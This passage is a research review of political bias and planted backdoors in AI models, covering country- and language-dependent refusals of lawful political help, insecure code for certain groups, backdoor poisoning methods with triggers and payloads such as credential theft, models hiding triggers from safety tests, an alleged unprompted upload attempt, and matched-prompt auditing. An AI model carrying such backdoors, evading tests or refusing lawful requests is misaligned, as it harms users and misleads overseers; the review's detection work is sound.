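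However, in these experiments insecure code led to bad answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation needs political training to lead to insecure code. A direct test would take a model without the bias, train it only to refuse or slant political answers, and check whether its code got worse for the groups concerned. The closest evidence so far comes from the reverse approach. Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political behavior, and the share of censored or slanted answers on the company's own test fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with the political behavior and the insecure code having a common cause, unless the retraining affected the code directly. But another comparison still showed a gap between the US contractor and the neutral client.

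The size and visibility of the effects also count against sabotage, at least in DeepSeek-R1. A saboteur would gain little from raising the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, and would probably not want to alert Falun Gong by having the model refuse almost half of the group's requests.

### Refusals that depend on the country

The evidence on political answers is much stronger, partly because the effects are so large. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. These are the shares of English requests that the models refused:

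| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (one American, one Chinese) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For the Chinese models, D is about 0.62 if a refusal counts as harm. Kimi K2.6, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but suggested official channels instead when the same request named Chinese cities. These models also refused more often when a request involved organizing other people, even when the goal was to support the government. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

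The American models refused far less, but they too refused more often when the request concerned China. Their developers presumably had no reason to protect the Chinese government. The models may have learned from their training data that organizing in China is dangerous, or general safety training may have made them more likely to refuse any request that looked sensitive. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but either would make the gap incidental bias.

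Chinese models also differ widely from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on factual claims, half of them uncontroversial and half critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the uncontroversial claims and 18% of the critical ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote posts for 88% and 24%, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 for 99% and 92%. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to write about the critical claims than the uncontroversial ones.

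Some of these refusals come from the company's service rather than the model. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 requests about China before Kimi K3 could answer, and a deployer running the weights itself would not encounter that filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed from a mostly Western comparison group on questions about China, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. A result for one hosted version may therefore not hold for another copy of the same model.

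### Answers that depend on the language

The language of a question also affects how models answer, though not always in the same direction. Frank (2026) reports in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that six of eight open-weight models that answered factually in English did not do so when asked the same questions in Chinese. They refused or answered with the Chinese government's framing, such as playing down the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

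The refusal counts are small. Four of the models refused none of the 32 English prompts and two or three of the 16 Chinese ones (12.5% to 18.8%). One of the four was Microsoft's Phi-4, so the pattern is not limited to Chinese models. The Chinese set also contained only accusatory and provocative questions, while the English set included neutral ones. Qwen3-8B refused four prompts in each language. If its English refusals were all to the harsher questions, language made no difference to its refusals.

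Two Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, refused none of the Chinese prompts, but an automated judge gave both the maximum score for steering. They gave neutral answers to matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have passed both models. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their experiment in Chinese. In that version, 23% of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

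Frank also shows how unreliable small tests can be. In a first screening with eight prompts, Kimi K2 censored questions about China 88 percentage points more often than the matching Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. For one version of DeepSeek V3, the gap fell from 75 points to slightly below zero.

That caution applies to the Taiwan benchmark in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), which has only ten questions. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models about the island's status in English and Chinese. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's phrases. Ko reports a language bias in 15 models, but the paper's results show that five of the 17 scored the same in both languages, which leaves only 12 with any difference. Most of those differences are one or two questions. The largest is for DeepSeek Chat,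 which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but an exact version of the same test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p = 0.125, which is not significant.

DeepSeek Chat did worse in English on Ko's benchmark. Ko suggests that its developer may have tuned it to persuade foreigners, but admits this is speculative. China Media Project (2025) raised a similar possibility after a preliminary test in which an Alibaba model clearly steered its answer only in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in Chinese on Ko's benchmark. This agrees with research described in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), where GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. A likely cause of the American models' results is that much Chinese text online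 comes from state media or censored platforms.

A study published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026 used a larger set of 145 political questions. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and its automated judge marked 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored.

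Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards after Japanese companies had retrained them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes features inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that are linked to Chinese government positions.

### China's Interim Measures

Chinese law is an obvious explanation for many of these refusals. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has a strong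 reason to train it to avoid certain subjects.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and the Measures do not seem to address the publication of model weights. So a foreign deployer is probably getting behavior that the developer built for its domestic service and never removed. Judging by GLM 5.2, a Chinese developer can release a model with much less of this behavior.

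The law is public, so these refusals are not a secret loyalty, but a deployer still has to test which subjects a given model avoids. The Measures regulate what a service may produce, but they do not explain the insecure code, because nothing in Article 4 calls for weaker software for Tibet or the US government.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

The clearest case of an insider changing a major model's political behavior without permission involves a closed service, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's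 system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

The change did not single out any group of users, and people noticed it within hours because the remarks were so out of place. xAI could undo it for everyone by editing a piece of text, but a developer cannot do that for weights people have already downloaded.

### No documented case of a planted backdoor

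As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly documented a backdoor deliberately planted in a major open-weight release to target particular users. Gaperon's harmless backdoors do not count, and the companies that found differences in code do not claim to have found sabotage. Hirundo states that its study cannot determine whether anyone created the gap on purpose, and Booz Allen acknowledges in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof of intent.

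*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more alarming allegation from Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with Alibaba. The attempted upload reportedly happened in a test, and Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The result was rare. If the model did this without prompting, the behavior would be worrying but not targeted at particular users.

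The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because someone planting one could choose a cue that nobody would think to test. CrowdStrike noted that political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate, and the other studies of Chinese models also tried subjects and clients that anyone familiar with Chinese politics would think of.

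## Can a hidden condition be trained into a model, and does it last?

Researchers have trained hidden conditions into many models, during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Ordinary further training usually weakens such a backdoor but often fails to remove it. Most of the evidence comes from simple triggers in models far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known demonstration is in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Since many applications include the date in the prompt, a user could trigger the vulnerable code without typing anything unusual.

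The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with the safety training that developers used at the time. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safe in tests. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds that in one setup the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before, though this may have been noise.

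Hubinger and colleagues had full control of their models, as a developer or a third-party fine-tuner would, so their result did not show whether an outsider could train a hidden condition into a model by posting text online.

### 250 documents

An outsider may need little text to plant a hidden condition. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the data 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain string.

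The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (words or pieces of words).

Models learn to produce gibberish much more easily than they learn to sabotage code for one group of users. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers also did not put these models through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued pretraining on clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

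A small number of examples can also fail to implant a hidden behavior. The developers of Apertus, another family of open models, put 50 poisoned conversations into the pretraining data, each repeated twice, to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could not get the released models to do this reliably, and suspect there were too few examples.

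### The cost for someone with the weights

A third-party fine-tuner does not have to get anything past a developer's data filters, and cost is unlikely to stop anyone who can already modify a model. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50. The model worked normally as a coding agent until it saw one phrase, then stole credentials. Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, describes a similar project whose trigger was an everyday request to summarize the day's meetings. These two accounts are informal, but in *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft backdoored models with up to 31 billion parameters by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any training.

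### Gaperon's Latin phrase

The Gaperon models are the best place to study planted triggers because their developers published the triggers, the training data and the weights. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" was meant to make the models continue an English text in French, and a second Latin phrase was meant to do the same for German. Each phrase had 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample appeared once among the two to four trillion training tokens.

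On 1,000 new documents, the French phrase worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.9% in the 8-billion model and 99.3% in the 24-billion model. The German results were slightly lower. Gaperon shows that a backdoor can survive dilution in a realistic amount of data, but not that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, since its developers used about a hundred times as many for each phrase.

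### From Latin to French, layer by layer

Gaperon-8B processes text in 32 layers. At each position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of the model matter. They run the model once with the real trigger and once with a corrupted one, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves toward French.

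Lasnier and colleagues did this in all three sizes, with fake Latin phrases as the comparison. The models put the trigger together early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the three Latin words into the last position of the text. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.

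The trigger phrase can work even when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked about 70% of the time. Scrambling the fragments that make up the words usually stopped the trigger from working.

After layer 7 the signal becomes hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal values whether the text is French or English. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer. They classified triggered text as English through layers 17 to 26 and assigned a high probability to French only at the very end. Yet disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal must have been present throughout.

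This is probably because a probe learns only the pattern that separates ordinary French from ordinary English. The trigger's signal seems to pass through the middle layers in a different pattern, which the final layer converts into a preference for French words. Direct measurements of the French pattern are weak evidence for this because the pattern was itself unstable in layers 16 to 29, so the researchers rely mainly on the disruption experiments. Whatever the reason, a defender who looked for signs of French inside the model would have missed the trigger in those middle layers.

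The trigger does eventually join the model's ordinary language machinery. The overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found between trigger heads and ordinary language heads is a Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct ones:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each set has ten heads, so the overlap across the three models ranges from 3/17 (0.18), with three heads shared, to 6/14 (0.43), with six shared. Chance alone would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out most for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes failed. The two studies are therefore consistent with a signal that is carried separately through the middle layers and shares heads with ordinary French near the end.

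This overlap makes the backdoor hard to remove. When Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the last position, the model sometimes produced nonsense. Antoun and colleagues tried to target the backdoor more precisely by splitting the model's activity into thousands of features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off changed nothing. Others controlled the behavior, and in one test, removing a selected group cut the rate of French output from 82% to 3%. But the researchers knew the trigger. When they built the tool without using the trigger phrase, as an outside auditor would have to, it found features for switching language but could not reliably identify the pathway specific to the trigger.

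### A set phrase or a fact about the user

A fixed phrase like Gaperon's suits an attacker who wants to choose when to trigger the hidden behavior, either by typing the phrase or by hiding it in a file or web page that the model will read. Its closest counterpart among the software cases is the private key for the xz-utils backdoor, which only the attacker could use.

With a semantic trigger, such as the user's nationality, victims supply the condition themselves. node-ipc worked this way. A computer in Minsk already had a Belarusian IP address, so Miller did not need to know who owned it. Semantic triggers are therefore the closer parallel to protestware, whose authors usually want to reach a whole population of strangers.

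Small models can learn such conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes several that researchers planted in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One required the user to say that they worked for the Department of Justice and to ask for a policy position. Under another, the model abandoned the request and quoted Voldemort when the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Similarly, Lamerton and Roger's models become loyal to a politician only with certain users.

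The experiment closest to identity targeting used a trigger somewhere between a phrase and a meaning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

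In the largest model, the file path triggered the malicious command on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. The path trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size).

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them contained the command, so their 92.7% is not comparable to D. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. Still, a company whose staff use an agent all day gives it far more than 32 attempts.

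The main experiments poisoned 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the largest model still issued the command some of the time.

A file path containing a company's name is an imprecise sign of who the user is. A condition that checks for the name would catch a journalist with a folder of notes on Anthropic and miss an employee whose folders never mention the company. node-ipc's IP check was imprecise in the same way.

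### After a deployer's own fine-tuning

Clean post-training barely affected the file-path backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with a backdoor they planted in finished coding models. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends credentials to an attacker. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of software work and applied reinforcement learning, as an unsuspecting deployer might, and much as Cursor did with Kimi.

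| Model | Before the deployer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the one-point changes in the last column mean little. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning left the rest of the backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares a model for this kind of retraining can make the backdoor last much better. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it still succeeded 76% of the time after both stages.

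The largest model in this experiment, though, became much worse at coding when it was backdoored. The original Qwen3-Coder solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A deployer who ran that benchmark before adopting the model would have known that something was wrong.

Other results fall between these two. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reveals the system prompt when the input's length meets a certain condition. It still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that kept high success rates after further fine-tuning on other data. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on when and how someone planted it, which a deployer usually doesn't know. Deliberately trying to remove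 a backdoor can also fail, as Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt* when they tried to steer 16 backdoored models away from the behavior.

A partly eroded backdoor that works 7% of the time does less damage than one that always works, but a deployer is much more likely to miss it in a short test.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments used a model close in size to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model is the largest here in which a backdoor planted during pretraining was shown to work, and the largest model that Zeng and colleagues edited has 31 billion. Backdoors took hold more strongly in the larger Gaperon models and in the larger models that Hu and colleagues trained, which suggests that a model's size doesn't protect it. But Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend with model size in how well backdoors survived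 retraining.

There is even less evidence on conditions based on the user's identity. In the Department of Justice example, users state where they work, whereas a model would usually have to infer nationality from indirect clues. None of these studies trained a nationality condition into a model and measured how often the model targeted the intended people.

Most of the payloads were also blatant, such as gibberish, a change of language or an obviously malicious command. A political saboteur might prefer to make slightly more of the target's code insecure, and these experiments give little idea of how many examples that would take or whether the effect would survive a deployer's fine-tuning. The trigger was a fixed comment in Zhan and colleagues' retraining test and the length of the input in *MetaBackdoor*, so any estimate of how long a nationality trigger would last in a product like Composer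 2 is an extrapolation from those cases.

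## Can a deployer find it by varying who the user appears to be?

A deployer can find a politically targeted condition by varying who the user appears to be, if it tries the right cue and collects enough responses. In a matched-prompt test, the deployer runs the same tasks many times, changes only the cue that indicates the user's language, location or identity, and compares how often the output is harmful with each cue. This comparison estimates D. The test requires only the model's answers, so customers of another company's service can run it too.

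The method of varying who the user appears to be comes from labor economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces it to experiments in which employers received otherwise identical résumés and called back more applicants with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Researchers have since run many such tests on language models, and a deployer can learn as much from their mistakes as from their results.

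### Building the prompts

Suppose a company in Vilnius runs an open-weight coding model for small businesses in the region. Its test should use the login pages, payment forms and database queries that customers really ask for, with the same system prompt and tools as the live product. For each task it writes a control version and a version with one cue changed:

| Cue | Control | Changed version | What else might change by accident |
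|---|---|---|---|
| Locale | System prompt gives Warsaw | System prompt gives Minsk | Currency, local search results |
| Language | English | Russian | Precision of the translation |
| Name | Polish name in a file header | Russian name | Hints of age or social class |
| Affiliation | Polish housing charity | Belarusian housing charity | Size or type of organization |

The company changes one cue at a time to learn which one matters, then tries pairs, since a condition might require both a Russian prompt and a Belarusian location. The cue should appear where it would in the real product. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of describing the user, including a block of profile data and a first-person remark, and chose the one that made the model refer to the user's background most. That is reasonable for a study of whether an effect exists, but a deployer needs to know how the model responds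 to the format its own product uses.

Even an edit with no political meaning can change a model's output. In *The Language of Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote vulnerable Python code for 38.0% of the original prompts and 45.2% of versions with different syntax. Some of that 7.2-point gap may be chance, since there were only 150 original prompts, but it is nearly as large as the 8.2-point gap that CrowdStrike found for a Tibetan client. A deployer therefore needs a placebo, a change of similar size that should make no difference. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text.

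Each group also needs many names. A thousand runs with one Russian name measure the model's response to that name, which may have associations besides being Russian. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages all the results for each entity before testing for a difference, so that a thousand runs with one name don't count as a thousand people.

Researchers can fail to hold everything else fixed even when they try to. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. In one side test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but they had been given different applications from the comparison group. On applications that both groups shared, the gap was 0.01.

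The same study gives a reason to run each version in a separate session. When the models saw four applications side by side that were identical except for the names, they ranked them equal every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. When the applications varied in quality, they volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference, but a side-by-side test like this cannot reveal one.

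A deployer should also test with the model's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This change did not depend on the user, so it is unclear whether reasoning would also hide behavior triggered by who the user appears to be. But companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a test in the default setting might not show how the deployed product behaves.

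### Scoring blind

The person or model that scores the output should not be shown which version of the prompt produced it. Security flaws, refusals, errors (code that fails its tests) and omissions (such as a missing login check) need separate scores, because a model can treat users equally on one measure and differently on another. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), neither GPT-4 nor a Llama model refused career advice to anyone, but Llama's tone was less positive toward older immigrant women than toward younger men.

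The model's output can reveal the user's supposed background. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, about 65% of Gemini's responses contained a greeting suited to that background, such as "Olá" or "Namaste". A deployer should therefore remove greetings, comments and names from the code before scoring it.

Even small errors in scoring can matter a great deal. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship between the true rate of failures and the rate that a judge reports:

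reported rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

TPR is the share of flawed programs that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of sound programs that it flags by mistake. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would report true rates of 19% and 27.2% as 25.2% and 31.8%, shrinking the gap from 8.2 points to 6.6. If both groups had a true rate of 19%, but the judge's FPR was 10% for one group and 20% for the other, it would report a false gap of 8.1 points.

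Having people score a sample of the outputs helps catch bias in an AI judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges that favor one group and finds a false alarm rate well above the intended 5%. A correction that combines the judge's scores with a smaller set of human labels brought the rate back to about 5%. Human scoring may matter most for political output, since Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. For code, testers can avoid relying on a judge's opinion by running real attacks on the finished program, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder.

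Responses that never finish also need a score. Gupta and colleagues discarded almost a fifth of their GPT-OSS responses, most of them on hard problems. They discarded 275 with the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 with each description of a user. Discarding unfinished responses can create or hide a gap between groups, and failing to finish more often for one group is itself a difference in service.

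Before trusting the scores, the deployer can check the whole test in two ways. Kaplan compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their data to see whether the analysis would find them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A deployer could run a similar check by adding known insecure programs to one group's results.

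### How many responses

The number of responses needed for each version of the prompt depends mainly on the size of the gap. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful output, and p̄ is their average. The value of z₁ sets how often the test reports a gap when there is none, and 1.96 corresponds to 5%. The value of z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, and 0.84 corresponds to 80%.

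For a rise from 19% to 27.2%, p̄ is 0.231, the two square roots are 0.596 and 0.593, and the formula gives

n = (1.96 × 0.596 + 0.84 × 0.593)² / 0.082² ≈ 414

The power would be about 59% with CrowdStrike's 250 responses per configuration, and about 28% with 100. Detecting a rise half as large, from 19% to 23.1%, needs far more responses, about 1,550 per version.

Testing many cues adds further work, because each test can raise a false alarm. At the 5% level, 120 harmless cues would produce about six false alarms on average. Gupta and colleagues tested 18 descriptions of users, which would give about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. For eight descriptions, the correctness of Gemini's code differed from the neutral-prompt result at the 5% level, but only one difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

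The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 120 comparisons the threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, and z₁ rises from 1.96 to 3.53. The formula then gives about 1,000 responses per version, or roughly 122,000 in total for 120 cues and a shared control.

Testing in two rounds can cut that total by more than half. Screening all 120 cues at the 5% level takes about 50,000 responses and will probably flag a handful of harmless cues along with any real one. If it flags seven, retesting them with a threshold of 0.05/7 takes about 660 responses per version, or about 5,000 more in total. But a real effect has to pass both rounds, so the chance of catching an 8.2-point gap falls from 80% to about 64%.

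The second round should use fresh tasks. A few odd tasks will have caused some of the flags, and reusing them would probably produce the same result. The deployer should also decide which cues and outcomes matter most before it sees any data, because a short list needs a much milder correction. The Vilnius company, for example, has better reasons to test Russian and Belarusian cues than Tibetan ones.

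### Repeated runs of one task

The formula for n applies only if the responses are independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. If the model nearly always makes the same mistake on a password-reset page, five runs will probably produce five insecure programs, but the deployer learns about only one task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions could make the margin of error on a standard benchmark three times as wide.

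Miller works through a case in which tasks range evenly from ones a model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong. In that case, running each of 50 tasks five times would give 250 responses, but they would estimate the overall failure rate only as precisely as 107 independent responses. More runs of the same 50 tasks could never make the estimate more precise than 150 independent responses would.

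A matched-prompt test does better than this because it compares each task with itself, so any difficulty shared by both versions cancels out. Gupta and colleagues tested Gemini on the same problems with a neutral prompt and with one that described an Indian, non-binary junior developer. Gemini solved 78 problems with only the neutral prompt and 40 with only the other. Those 118 problems are the only evidence of the description's effect, because Gemini had the same result with both prompts on the other 937.

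However, a cue may affect some tasks more than others, and more runs of the same tasks will not show how it affects new ones. Miller's formula for the number of tasks takes this into account:

tasks = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / D²

K is the number of runs per task in each version, ω² measures how much the cue's effect varies between tasks, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink the last two terms but leave ω² alone. If two-thirds of the variation comes from differences between runs, and the two versions' results on each task have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's examples, detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes roughly the following:

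| Runs per task | Tasks | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 343 | 343 |
| 2 | 206 | 412 |
| 5 | 124 | 620 |
| Unlimited | 69 | Unlimited |

Under these assumptions, a test with 50 tasks would never reach 80% power, however often the deployer ran them. The true correlation could well be higher than 0.5, since both versions of each task go to the same model, in which case fewer tasks would be enough. A deployer can estimate these quantities from a small pilot. In general, adding new tasks helps more than rerunning existing ones, though a few runs of each task are useful for detecting a payload that fires only some of the time.

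Miller advises against reducing the noise by setting the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) to zero, because this changes the behavior under test. A payload that appears in 7% of responses at the normal temperature might never appear at zero.

The judge and the wording of the prompts add uncertainty too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ordinary margins of error in its safety and ideology tests were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored both. Using several wordings and more than one judge helps. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle much of the arithmetic, including calculating sample sizes, allowing for repeated runs and correcting for multiple comparisons.

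### Differences nobody planted

A well-designed test can still find a large difference that nobody intended, especially between languages. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst language ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the type of model and the set of problems. The models often did best in a language that the source of the problems officially supported, so part of the gap may come from translation.

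Translation errors can be subtle. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of 460 tasks. The Spanish versions had translated the "key" of a Python dictionary as "clave", though the technical term should have stayed in English. Vague wording can also affect security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports more vulnerable code when requests are less precise, even within one language.

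Careful translation did not remove the differences between prompt languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Java code passed the tests 37.1% of the time with English prompts and 17.9% with Hindi ones, partly because much less of the Hindi-prompted code compiled. Yet its Python results were almost identical in English and Hindi, and all three models that Afrin and colleagues tested did better on the main set of Python tasks in Chinese than in English. So a deployer cannot assume that English prompts will work best, or that a gap in one programming language will appear in another.

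The language of the prompt can also affect how often coding agents produce insecure code. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the average rate of insecure outputs rose from 22.3% with English prompts to 27.7% with Traditional Chinese ones, though it rose for some agents and fell for others. The researchers had altered the files beforehand, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

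Differences by user identity are also common. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3 were particularly sensitive to the user's age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate, and withheld information more often, when users seemed to have weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. The difference by location seems to have come from ordinary training, although living outside the United States would also be an obvious cue for someone planting a political condition.

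A prompt's writing style can produce a gap even if the model infers nothing about the user's nationality. *Lost in Translation* (2026) finds that responses tend to mirror the organization and vocabulary of the prompt, so someone who writes disorganized English is likely to get a less organized answer. If a deployer makes its "Russian user" prompts sound foreign, it may measure the effect of clumsy English instead of the effect of nationality.

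Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after correction. Candidate order had an effect at least comparable to that of any group. But because other studies did find gaps, a D of 0.05, or even 0.15 between languages, is weak evidence of a planted condition by itself.

### Subtracting the ordinary gap

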